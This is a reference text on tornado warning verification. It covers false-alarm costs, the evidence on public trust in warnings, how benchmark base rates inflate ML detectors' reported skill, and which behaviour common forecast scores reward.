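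The time lost to false alarms depends most on the share of people who shelter. As a rough calculation, suppose that an average tornado warning covers 20,000 people and that one in ten of them shelters for half an hour. Each false alarm then takes 1,000 hours of people's time, and 2,080 false alarms a year take about 2 million hours. If everybody sheltered, the total would be ten times as high. Both the number of people and the share who shelter are invented. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its tornado warnings, so the real share is unknown.

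The calculation also shows that the direct costs of false alarms fall as people lose trust in warnings. These costs are highest in a town that responds to every warning and almost zero in one that ignores them, but people who ignore warnings are in more danger when a tornado comes.

False alarms affect responders differently because they work during a warning instead of sheltering. They call in staff, pay overtime, move vehicles and answer calls from the public, and a crew waiting for one storm cannot attend to anything else. On days with tornadoes, more than half of the false alarms come after the last tornado has ended, according to *Examining Subdaily Tornado Warning Performance and Associated Environmental Characteristics* (2021), and they are twice as likely then as before the first one. Crews may be searching damaged houses by then, and if a new warning is issued, they must choose between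 continuing under a possible tornado and stopping for one that probably won't come.

### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Many forecasters fear the loss of trust from false alarms more than the lost hours. For false alarms to cause harm this way, people have to notice them, trust warnings less as a result, take less action the next time, and suffer for it. No single study covers all of these steps.

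In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to hold other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher. The results held up when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

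Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning, so we can only guess how false alarms might lead to casualties. A place with many false alarms may also be a place where storms are hard to forecast, or where people are more exposed in ways that the regression did not capture. They estimated that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally, and concluded that a weather service could not save lives by warning less often to reduce false alarms, or by warning more often to detect more storms.

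In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone in counties affected by 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the event. They compared what people said they had done with the county's actual false alarm ratio over the previous three years. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Based on the study's coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter.

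However, people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. When asked to rate their frequency in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false-alarm ratios above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived frequency, and the perceived frequency did not predict what people did. If false alarms changed behaviour here, the effect did not depend on how common people thought they were.

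The counties also differed in the storm, the time of day and the local news coverage, and those differences could explain the result instead. Each event took place in one county, so the county false-alarm ratio had at most 17 different values. The 804 interviews are therefore weaker evidence of the ratio's effect than a sample of that size would usually be. Only 11% of the telephone sample responded, and 31% of those who did were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in the counties. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution and ask for more evidence.

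The next large study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), reports four surveys of 4,162 adults in total in the southeastern United States. In contrast to the earlier result, neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Like Trainor's respondents, these people thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions did not correlate with the actual ratio. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, but so were those who thought warnings were more accurate. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and more correct warnings, and also take more care.

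A laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal, avoids most of these complications. In it, 354 psychology students played the role of a road maintenance company and decided each day whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, in play money that could earn them a real prize. Some students received advice from a decision aid. In the ordinary version, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). In another version, 38 of 56 were false alarms (68%). Students who used the version with more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions.

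The researchers called the effect moderate, but it appeared after an increase of only four percentage points in the ratio, about the size of the national improvement in tornado warnings since 2007. Stating the probability of freezing improved compliance and decision quality more than cutting false alarms did. Similarly, emergency managers in NOAA's trials liked having probabilities early on. However, a student managing a $35,000 monthly budget on a screen has much less to consider than someone deciding whether to sound a siren.

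The four studies conflict less than they appear to. The students saw every forecast and every outcome, so they could learn the system's error rate. County residents see a few warnings a year, remember some of them, and rarely find out whether a tornado touched down elsewhere in the warned area. It would be unsurprising if the students reacted strongly to false alarms and residents reacted weakly or not at all. The studies also measure different things. Deaths depend on housing and the time of night as well as on trust, and people's accounts of what they did can be unreliable even a few weeks later.

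Trainor and colleagues review older research on hurricanes and floods, which mostly found no effect of false alarms. They also describe work by Ripberger and colleagues that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and linked lower trust to what people said they would do in future. The evidence makes it plausible that false alarms weaken the public's response somewhat, but it does not show a large effect, and the study with the most respondents found none.

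### Close calls

People and verifiers count different things as false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a real threat that did not develop as forecast, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Official statistics combine the first two categories and leave out siren tests and malfunctions.

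A close call is a warning that narrowly misses counting as a hit. The tornado may pass a mile outside the warned area or form five minutes after the warning expires, or the storm may bring destructive winds but no tornado. Trainor and colleagues suggest that dividing warnings into hits and false alarms may be too rigid for how the public sees such events. For example, all three false alarms in the record of tornado emergencies came from the Arkansas storm of April 2022, whose winds were severe enough that people who took shelter had little reason to feel misled.

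The official count can also understate how often people are warned of a tornado that never reaches them. In an invented but realistic case, a warning covers 300 square miles, and a tornado cuts a path ten miles long and a tenth of a mile wide. The warning counts as a hit, though the tornado struck one square mile and people in the other 299 saw some rain and perhaps some hail. If 31% of such warnings have a tornado, the chance that it strikes a given house in the warned area is about one in a thousand. Someone who counted every warning without damage to their own house as a false alarm would get a false-alarm ratio of about 99.9%. Most of Trainor's respondents thought false alarms were rare, so few people can be counting that way. They seem to judge a warning by whether the threat was real, so they don't treat a close call as a false alarm.

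Two automated programs with the same false alarm ratio can therefore deserve very different treatment. If one program's false alarms come from storms that go on to flatten trees and the other's come from wind farms, people will keep using the first for longer. Developers could report how many of their false alarms were close calls, defined as those with wind damage or a tornado within a set distance and time.

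### Officials see every warning

All of this evidence comes from the public or from students. Emergency managers, by contrast, receive every warning for their county, find out afterwards what happened, and may have to explain the overtime to a mayor. The public may keep trusting warnings because it doesn't know the false alarm ratio, but that can't protect the trust of managers, who see each false alarm.

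Experience might make officials more tolerant of false alarms. Officials who know that two in three tornado warnings are false alarms will probably not take one more as a sign that forecasters have become careless. In its report for fiscal year 2005, NOAA cited national surveys in which emergency managers and the media called a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer lead times and better detection. But NOAA gave no numbers, and it had a motive to mention the surveys because it was explaining why it had missed its own false alarm target. One city manager in the testbed trials, by contrast, was reluctant to raise false alarms.

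The road-salting experiment is probably the closest guide, because its participants, like officials, made the same kind of decision repeatedly, bore the consequences of their errors and saw the results. If that is right, officials will react to a poor false alarm ratio sooner than the public does, but less strongly when warnings state a probability. The experiment also suggests that a new automated tool with many false alarms would lose its users quickly, because forecasters and managers will check it against events from the first week and won't have seen it succeed in earlier storms.

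### What a miss costs

The harm from a missed tornado varies far more than the harm from a false alarm, because most missed tornadoes kill no one and a very few could kill dozens. NOAA noted in its reply to Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone. Half of the deadly ones kill one person, and a quarter kill five or more. Wolff and colleagues found that tornadoes of EF3 or stronger made up less than 2.5% of all tornadoes from 2014 to 2023 but caused 76.5% of the deaths.

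Forecasters are better at warning of the more dangerous tornadoes. For many years after 2000, they gave advance warning of about 90% of EF3 tornadoes, compared with 60–70% of the weakest, according to Brooks and Correia. They also cite Simmons and Sutter, who found that deaths fell as lead time rose to 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. The fall in average lead time after 2011, from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes, may therefore have done less harm than the fall in detection, though many warnings still gave people only a few minutes.

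A warning can mostly prevent deaths and injuries. NOAA argues that almost all property loss from tornadoes is damage to buildings, which nobody can prevent in 15 minutes, so it resisted the evaluators' proposal to judge tornado warnings by economic losses. Missed tornadoes also reduce trust, if Ripberger and colleagues are right, and Barnes writes in a student research paper that the public forgives false alarms more readily than missed tornadoes. That would give forecasters a reason to warn in doubtful cases, regardless of their targets.

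From 2012, forecasters avoided about six false alarms for each additional tornado that went without advance warning. If fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes are deadly, then on average at least 67 would have to lose their warning to include one deadly tornado, and forecasters would avoid about 400 false alarms in exchange. The true number is probably higher, because the tornadoes that lost their warnings were mostly weak. Under the invented figures used earlier, 400 false alarms would take up 400,000 hours of people's time. Whether a few minutes' notice of one deadly tornado justifies that depends on how many lives the notice would save and how much the false alarms weaken the response to it, and nobody has measured either well enough to decide.

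## Why can a detector that scores well on a benchmark raise mostly false alarms in service?

About 69% of the Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, and developers of automated tornado detectors often report much lower figures. Comparing the two is usually unfair to the forecasters, because developers tend to test on collections of past storms in which tornadoes are far more common than in a radar's live feed. The false alarm ratio depends heavily on how common tornadoes are, so a detector can keep the same detection rate in service and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

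### The samples in TorNet

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases on which developers can test their programs and compare results. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the public benchmark TorNet. Each of its 203,133 samples is a set of radar images showing one area at one moment and 5, 10 and 15 minutes earlier. The area extends 80 km outward along the radar beam and 60 degrees around the antenna. The samples date from August 2013 to August 2022 and fall into three groups. *KANs Layer Integration* (Yang, Vilataj and colleagues, 2025) gives exact counts for the groups.

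| Group | How the researchers chose it | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed tornadoes | All available cases in the official storm record | 13,857 | 6.8% |
| Tornado warnings with no tornado | Warned storms, except where a confirmed tornado occurred within 30 minutes | 64,510 | 31.8% |
| Other storms and rain | A subset of everything from light showers to severe thunderstorms with no tornado warning | 124,766 | 61.4% |

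Veillette's team kept every tornado it could but only some of the far more numerous storms without tornadoes. The 6.8% therefore depends on how many of those other storms the team kept, and forecasters cannot use it to estimate how often storms produce tornadoes.

About a third of the non-tornadic samples in TorNet come from tornado warnings that proved false. These samples make TorNet a much harder test than a random sample of rain and thunderstorms, because a forecaster had examined each storm and expected a tornado. Without them, a program could score well just by telling rotating storms from ordinary rain, but in service it would raise an alarm for almost every rotating storm.

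The TorNet benchmark is mainly meant to let researchers develop algorithms and compare them on the same data. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, describe it as a public challenge open to people outside meteorology. *Intelligent Tornado Prediction Engine*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's page about the project that produced TorNet, suggests that the resulting models could direct forecasters' attention to the most dangerous storms. Veillette and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to measure the false detection rate. But they warn that the collection is "heavily biased" towards tornadoes compared with what a forecaster would observe, so a false alarm ratio measured on it does not apply in a forecast office.

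### Scores on the benchmark

Veillette and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images, and compared it with simpler methods, including the Tornado Vortex Signature algorithm (TVS), a rule-based detector already used on the American radar network. The AUC in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tornadic sample above a randomly chosen non-tornadic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

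| Detector | Accuracy | AUC | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no tornado" | 93.7% | 0.50 | 0 |
| TVS | 92.6% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Neural network | 95.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here because a program that never detects anything scores higher on it than the TVS. On the other two measures, the neural network was clearly better than the old algorithm and somewhat better than the random forest.

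The network's CSI rose from 0.34 to 0.52 when the researchers left out the false warnings, which were the hard cases, and its AUC fell to 0.79 when they kept only tornadoes and false warnings. The network is therefore much better at separating tornadoes from ordinary storms than from the storms that mislead forecasters, and forecasters most need help with the second task. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that the network correctly classified over 85% of tornadoes rated EF2 or higher, but it gives no false alarm figure for that result, and a detector can reach almost any detection rate if it is allowed enough false alarms.

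Later work has brought little clear improvement. Yang and colleagues trained many variations of six kinds of network, and the best had an AUC of 0.875, against 0.874 for the original. At the threshold they used, that network correctly flagged 400 tornadic samples and raised 106 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 21%, but it missed 80% of the tornadic samples. Its CSI works out to about 0.19, no better than that of the TVS, though a lower threshold might have raised it.

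DeepGuess's *ResNet3D-18 for Tornado Detection* (2026), a developer's description of its own model, reports a higher AUC, 0.896, for detecting tornadoes in progress. But the developer used a different selection of 24,862 events, so this score cannot be ranked against the others.

### One detector at two base rates

An invented example shows the effect of the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 70% of tornadic cases (POD 0.70) and raises an alarm for 2% of the others (POFD 0.02). It examines 100,000 cases from a collection with the same share of tornadoes as TorNet, then 100,000 from a live feed in which one case in a thousand is tornadic.

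| | Base rate 6.8% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadic cases | 6,800 | 100 |
| Other cases | 93,200 | 99,900 |
| Hits (70% of tornadic cases) | 4,760 | 70 |
| False alarms (2% of other cases) | 1,864 | 1,998 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm ratio | 28% | 97% |
| CSI | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the cases are non-tornadic in both columns. The hits fall from 4,760 to 70 because there are so few tornadoes left to detect. With *b* as the base rate, the general formula is:

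FAR = POFD × (1 − *b*) / [POD × *b* + POFD × (1 − *b*)]

To keep its false alarm ratio at 28% in the live feed, the detector could raise an alarm in only 0.027% of harmless cases, or about one in 3,650. Its actual rate is 2%, about 73 times as high.

The DeepGuess page shows how a benchmark figure can mislead. It reports a false alarm ratio of 4% and a detection rate of 89% for predicting tornadoes before they form, and tells users that when the model warns, "it's almost always right". The page doesn't state the share of tornadoes in its test set, but its other figures imply roughly a fifth or more. Even on the easiest group of non-tornadic storms, the model raised a false alarm 0.9% of the time. If that rate held in a feed with one tornadic case in a thousand, about 91% of its alarms would be false. The developer acknowledges that it has not tested the model on quiet weather.

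### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

A probability learned on one dataset will also be wrong on another with a different base rate. Veillette and colleagues calibrated their network so that about half of the samples it gave a 50% probability were tornadic, but this holds only when the mix of storms is similar to TorNet's.

The correction uses odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. The calculation has three steps.

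1. Convert both base rates to odds. A base rate of 6.8% gives 0.068 / 0.932 = 0.0730, and 0.1% gives 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.0010.
2. Divide the new odds by the old ones. Here 0.0010 / 0.0730 is about 0.0137, or 1/73.
3. Multiply the odds of each forecast by this number and convert the result back to a probability.

A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.0137, a probability of about 1.4%. A forecast of 90% becomes 11%, and one of 99% becomes 58%. A storm needs an original forecast of 98.6% to have an even chance of being tornadic in the live feed.

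The correction works because a forecast depends on how common tornadoes are and on how much more likely a tornadic storm is than a harmless one to produce the radar image. It adjusts only for how common tornadoes are, so it assumes that tornadic storms look the same in service as in the benchmark, and that harmless storms do too. It does not change the ranking of storms, so it repairs calibration without making the detector better at telling tornadic storms from harmless ones.

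The assumption holds only roughly for TorNet. False tornado warnings make up a third of its harmless cases, and a live feed contains far more plain rain. Rain is easier to dismiss, so the false detection rate should be lower in service than on the benchmark, which means the calculation with a fixed 2% is probably too pessimistic.

The automated tornado probabilities in Calhoun and colleagues' evaluation were too high. Besides unreported tornadoes, a mismatch in base rates may help explain this, since a program trained on data with a larger share of tornadoes than occurs in service would overestimate their probability.

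### Real storms on tornado days and on all days

In *Deep Learning on Three-Dimensional Multiscale Data for Next-Hour Tornado Prediction*, Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks to predict whether a storm would produce a tornado within the next hour and tested both on storms from 2011. The data for one came mainly from days with at least one tornado, while the data for the other covered every day. Most of the percentages below follow from the paper's counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

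| | Mainly tornado days | Every day |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 130,955 | 4,159,577 |
| Base rate | 3.52% | 0.24% |
| Detection rate | 48% | 27% |
| False detection rate | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| False alarm ratio | 53% | 71% |
| CSI | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The every-day network has the better AUC and false detection rate, but more of its alarms are false and it misses more tornadoes. Lagerquist and colleagues attribute its higher AUC to the many easy cases in its data, such as midwinter storms, and its lower CSI mainly to the lower base rate.

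If the first network's detection rate and false detection rate had stayed the same at the lower base rate, about 95% of its alarms would have been false. Only 71% of the second network's alarms were false, partly because everyday storms are easier to dismiss and its threshold was higher. The two networks also used different radar data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate. It does suggest that the simple formula correctly predicts a larger share of false alarms at a lower base rate but overestimates the increase.

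The base rate depends on how developers count cases. Lagerquist's team counted each storm once every five minutes and labelled it tornadic if a tornado followed within the hour. A storm tracked for an hour before its tornado therefore supplied about a dozen tornadic cases. Counting each county once an hour would give a very different base rate, roughly 0.004%, because the United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year spread over 3,100 counties and 8,760 hours. Both methods are legitimate, but a false detection rate measured with one cannot meaningfully be combined with a base rate from the other. The 0.1% in the invented example is only an illustration.

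### Known storms and repeated alarms

A detector also has less to do on TorNet than in service. The researchers placed each sample around a storm they had already picked out, at a time for which they knew whether there was a tornado. In service, a detector has to search the whole radar scan every few minutes, every day of the year.

The scoring also ignores where in the image the network locates a tornado. The network calculates a likelihood for each part of the image, and the test uses only the highest one. If the image contains a tornado but the highest likelihood is tens of kilometres away from it, the sample still counts as a hit, even though a warning drawn around that spot would miss the tornado. Veillette and colleagues adapted the network to produce likelihood maps of full radar scans, and they show results for two storm episodes. In the episode with tornadoes, most of the tornado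 tracks lined up with high likelihoods, and in the one without, the likelihoods stayed below 50%. These results are encouraging, but two episodes are too few to estimate a false alarm ratio.

Detectors in service also check the same storm repeatedly, and two with the same benchmark score can raise false alarms for very different numbers of storms. Suppose a detector with a 2% false detection rate checks a harmless storm every five minutes for an hour, 12 times in all. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, so forecasters get brief false alarms from roughly one harmless storm in five. If the errors depend entirely on the storm, 2% of harmless storms set off an alarm at every check and the rest never do, so forecasters get hour-long false alarms from one harmless storm in fifty.

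Scoring each image separately can also make a detector look worse than it is. *GAIA* (2025), which tests a satellite-based model on tropical cyclones, counts a detection as a false alarm if it comes before the dataset first labels the cyclone. Some of these detections are early warnings, so the developers report early detections separately.

### Related storms in training and test data

Successive radar images of one storm look much alike. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, a network can score well by recognising a storm it trained on. Researchers call this leakage. TorNet often has several samples of the same event, so it would be vulnerable to leakage under a random split. One outbreak of 21 tornadoes in April 2014 supplied 70 samples.

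Veillette and colleagues therefore kept related storms together. They split the calendar into 20-day blocks, trained on storms that began in the first 17 days of each block, and tested on those from the last three. They also removed any training sample that was very close to a test sample in both time and place. This deals with the most obvious leakage, but a weather system that lasts several days can still produce storms in both sets. Lagerquist and colleagues were stricter, leaving a week between their sets and reserving a full year for the final test. Even a full year may be unrepresentative, as their tornado-day network scored noticeably better on 2011 than on the years used to tune it.

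Veillette's team describes a split of TorNet in which the training and test sets both span the full period. Yang and colleagues describe the split as strictly chronological, with earlier years for training and later ones for testing, and say that this approximates operational forecasting, but their sample counts match the split that Veillette's team describes. The scores therefore measure how well a network does on new storms from the same years as its training data. A forecast office needs to know how well it will do next spring, perhaps after a change in the radar software.

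### An unfamiliar region and radar network

In *Analysis of Generalization Performance of Tornado Detection Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on TorNet and applied them without further training to radar data from 32 tornadoes in eastern China.

| Detector | Detection rate, US | Detection rate, China | FAR, US | FAR, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest modelled on TORP | 75% | 56% | 33% | 34% |
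| Gradient-boosted trees | 72% | 48% | 31% | 29% |
| Neural network | 71% | 41% | 31% | 39% |

All three detected fewer tornadoes in China, and the neural network's performance fell the most. Rotation in the Chinese storms was weaker, with a typical peak about 30% below the American one. The radar data also contained artefacts that look like rotation, which live systems try to filter out. The neural network had a further disadvantage because the Chinese data lacked the second of the two antenna angles it needed, so the researchers used a copy of the first instead.

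When Jiang and colleagues multiplied the rotation measurements by 1.35 to match American values, the random forest's detection rate recovered to 69%, but its false alarm ratio rose to 44% and its CSI barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44. A forecaster who warns more readily makes much the same trade. The sample is small, and 17 of the 32 tornadoes occurred on two days, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

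The false alarm ratios in the table are lower than either country should expect in service. For the American test, the researchers chose equal numbers of tornadoes, false warnings and other storms, so a third of the cases were tornadic. A detection rate of 75% and a false alarm ratio of 33% then mean the detector raised alarms on roughly 18% of the non-tornadic samples. At TorNet's own base rate of 6.8%, the same detector would have a false alarm ratio of about 77%, or somewhat less because TorNet has a smaller share of hard cases. The Chinese data came from tornado events, so they can't show how often the detectors would raise alarms on ordinary days.

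### Tornadoes that nobody reported

All these scores use the official storm reports as ground truth. Lagerquist and colleagues note that many tornadoes go unreported, especially at night and in sparsely populated areas. If a detector correctly identifies one of them, the detection counts as a false alarm. Missing reports in the training data also train a network to classify tornadic storms as non-tornadic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *TorNet* (2024) announced a new version of its dataset that corrected a small number of wrongly labelled images.

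To limit the problem, Lagerquist and colleagues also scored their networks on tornadoes of EF2 or stronger, which usually last long enough and do enough damage for someone to report them. The AUC improved. Better reporting may explain part of this, but strong tornadoes also have clearer radar signatures.

To test whether missing reports could explain a poor false alarm ratio, Lagerquist's team examined the 100 most confident false alarms from each network. They concluded that most of these storms really had no tornado. Most came in the evening and near towns, where people would probably have noticed a tornado. Forecasters had issued tornado warnings for 76 of the 100 storms in one set and 47 in the other, and the Weather Service usually looks for reports after it warns. The less confident alarms, and those at night in open country, may include more unreported tornadoes.

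Some labels would be arbitrary even with perfect reporting, because a funnel cloud that touches down for a few seconds and does little damage counts as a tornado, but one that almost reaches the ground does not. A detector that gives both storms the same probability will be wrong about one of them.

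## What behaviour do the usual scores reward?

Developers use scores to choose between detectors and to set the probability that triggers an alarm, and weather services use them as annual targets. A badly chosen score can therefore make warnings worse. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) check for this by asking what forecasters would do if they cared only about the score.

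The table below applies their question to the invented service from the start of this reference, which had 50 events in 10,000 cases and issued 100 warnings, 40 of them hits. It assumes that the forecaster has a well-calibrated probability for every case.

| Score | Best policy for a forecaster who cares only about that score |
|---|---|
| Detection rate (POD) | Always warn |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | Never warn, or only when certain |
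| Accuracy | Warn above 50% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | Warn above 27% |
| Peirce score, two-category Gerrity score | Warn above 0.5% |
| Extremal Dependence Score | Always warn |

### Detection rates, false alarm ratios and annual targets

The surest way to raise a detection rate is to warn all the time, because false alarms don't lower it, and a system that stays silent is surest to keep its false alarm ratio down, since that ratio doesn't count misses. Both figures are still worth publishing, because an emergency manager wants to know how often a storm will arrive without warning and how often a warning will be false. But they often don't show which of two systems is better. If one detects 80% of events with a false alarm ratio of 70%, and the other detects 60% with a ratio of 50%, the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

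Some services try to solve this by setting a target for each. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, aims for a detection rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% for fire weather warnings in each of its reporting regions. In their simulations, a forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities could reasonably start the year by issuing warnings when the probability is at least about 30%. The problem arises near the end of the year, when the forecaster can see which target might be missed.

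In this invented example, a region has had 40 dangerous fire days and will have eight more before the year ends.

| | So far | Year's total if the forecaster warns as before | Year's total if the forecaster warns only when almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous days | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Hits | 34 | 41 | 36 |
| False alarms | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| Detection rate | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| False alarm ratio | 41% | 41% | 40% |
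| Both targets met? | No | No | Yes |

A forecaster who catches seven of the last eight dangerous days misses the target, while one who catches only two of them meets it. If the detection rate were the score at risk of missing its target, the forecaster would have the opposite incentive and might warn even when the chance of dangerous weather was very small.

The targets are also harder to meet in regions where dangerous days are rarer, even for equally good forecasters. A very accurate service will meet them under almost any policy, so it has little reason to improve. Taggart and colleagues describe an incentive and don't claim that Australian forecasters have acted on it. American forecasters did respond to the pressure over false alarms after 2011, and they missed more tornadoes as a result. The National Weather Service's goals for the two figures have the same form as the Australian ones.

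### Warning whenever the risk is above average

In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado predictions that were right more than 96% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Later that year C. S. Peirce proposed scoring forecasts by the detection rate minus the false detection rate. Never warning scores 0 − 0 and always warning scores 1 − 1, so both get zero. Finley gets 0.52, because he predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms in 2,752 quiet cases. The Gerrity score, which meteorologists use for forecasts with several categories, is identical to Peirce's when there are only two.

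A forecaster maximises the expected Peirce score by warning whenever the probability of an event exceeds the base rate. In the invented service, one more hit adds 1/50 to the score and one more false alarm subtracts 1/9,950, so a hit offsets 199 false alarms. An extra warning therefore raises the expected score if it has better than a 1 in 200 chance of being right, which is the base rate.

Suppose the service follows this rule and issues 1,000 more warnings, of which 8 are hits and 992 are false alarms. Its Peirce score rises from 0.79 to 0.85, though few emergency managers would call the change an improvement. Its false alarm ratio rises from 60% to 96%, and its CSI falls from 0.36 to 0.04.

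Ebert and Milne nevertheless argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate measure of skill for rare and severe events. One of their reasons is that missing a disaster is usually worse than raising a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct rejections. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The forecaster with fewer misses gets a higher Peirce score, 0.82 against 0.50, while both have a CSI of 0.45.

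They are right that the two errors deserve different weights, but the Peirce score bases its weights on the base rate, which is unrelated to the harm each error does. If the invented service added 10,000 quiet winter hours to its records, a hit would offset 399 false alarms instead of 199, though a missed storm would do no more harm than before. The base rate is also unknown until the year is over. Taggart and colleagues note that a forecaster might start by warning at 5% and later find that the best threshold has dropped to 2%.

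The Peirce score is more useful for comparing how well two systems tell events from non-events on the same cases, at thresholds chosen for other reasons. Ebert and Milne would also use it to choose the threshold for avalanche forecasts. That may be tolerable where avalanches are fairly common, but setting a tornado threshold this way would give a county far too many warnings.

The Extremal Dependence Score has a more extreme incentive. Its inventors wanted a measure that would remain informative for very rare events, because most scores shrink towards trivial values as events become rarer. With *b* as the base rate, the formula is:

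EDS = 2 ln(*b*) / ln(*b* × POD) − 1

The score does not count false alarms. A forecaster who always warns has a detection rate of 1, which makes the fraction equal to 2 and the score a perfect 1. According to Taggart and colleagues, the German Weather Service has used this score to assess its short-range warning system.

In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) advise calculating the score only after adjusting the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. This removes the reward for constant warning, and the score can then help to show whether skill persists as events become more extreme. They also developed replacement scores, which they report do not depend on the base rate and are harder to manipulate. According to ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, researchers have since applied one of these to ECMWF's rain forecasts and those of the UK Met Office.

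### The critical success index

The CSI avoids both extremes, which is partly why it is so popular for severe weather. It also has a built-in threshold. To find it, suppose the hits, misses and false alarms so far add up to *D*, so the CSI is hits / *D*. Then suppose there is one more storm, with probability *p* of producing an event.

1. If the event happens, *D* grows by one whether or not the forecaster warned, because the storm counts as either a hit or a miss. Having warned also adds a hit, which makes the score higher by 1 / (*D* + 1).
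2. If the event does not happen, staying silent changes nothing. A warning adds a false alarm, which lowers the score from hits / *D* to hits / (*D* + 1). The difference is CSI / (*D* + 1).
3. On average, then, warning raises the score if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × CSI.

Rearranging the last line gives the rule:

Warn if *p* > CSI / (1 + CSI) = hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

For a system with a CSI of 0.50, the threshold is 0.50 / 1.50, or 0.33. For a weaker system with a CSI of 0.25, it is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. If both systems give the same storm a 25% chance of producing a tornado, a forecaster trying to maximise CSI should warn only when using the weaker system, even though the storm and the people in its path are the same. American tornado warnings had a CSI of roughly 0.24 from 2012 to 2016, which implies a threshold of about 20%.

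Forecasts also become less skilful at longer lead times, so the rule sets a lower threshold for early warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that a service may want the reverse, requiring more confidence for early warnings so that it has to withdraw fewer of them.

Machine-learning developers often use F1, a score closely related to the CSI that equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is half the highest F1 the system can reach. This is the same rule as for the CSI, and because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 50%. A service that wanted to be 70% sure before closing an airport would need a higher threshold than the one that maximizes its score.

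They also show that the right decision about one storm depends on all the other storms in the batch. A storm with a 10% chance deserves a warning if it is the most threatening of the season, but not in a season full of storms at 50%, when the threshold is about 33%. A program that cannot tell storms apart gets its best F1, and so its best CSI, by warning every time, which gives it a CSI equal to the base rate. That is almost zero for tornadoes, but 0.25 on a test set where a quarter of the cases are events.

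The main argument for the CSI is that it needs no count of correct rejections. Ebert and Milne accept that such scores help when that count is unknown, but they think this is unusual for rare and severe events. For tornado warnings, however, the count is usually unknown, because verifiers can count quiet cases in many ways. The CSI is therefore sensible for comparing two systems on the same storms, provided the developer also reports the frequency bias. It is poorly suited to deciding when to warn, for which Taggart and colleagues propose a score with a fixed threshold.

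### Scoring only the disasters

After a deadly storm, people ask whether forecasters predicted it, but they rarely ask about disasters that forecasters predicted and that never happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only after disasters favours people who exaggerate.

Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened. Suppose that on a certain kind of day, 20 mm of rain falls nine times in ten and 100 mm falls once in ten. The single forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 28 mm. If a reviewer scores only the days with 100 mm, the best forecast is 100 mm every time, even though it is far too high on nine days out of ten. In general, scoring only the extreme days changes the best forecast from the mean of all possible outcomes to the mean of the extreme ones.

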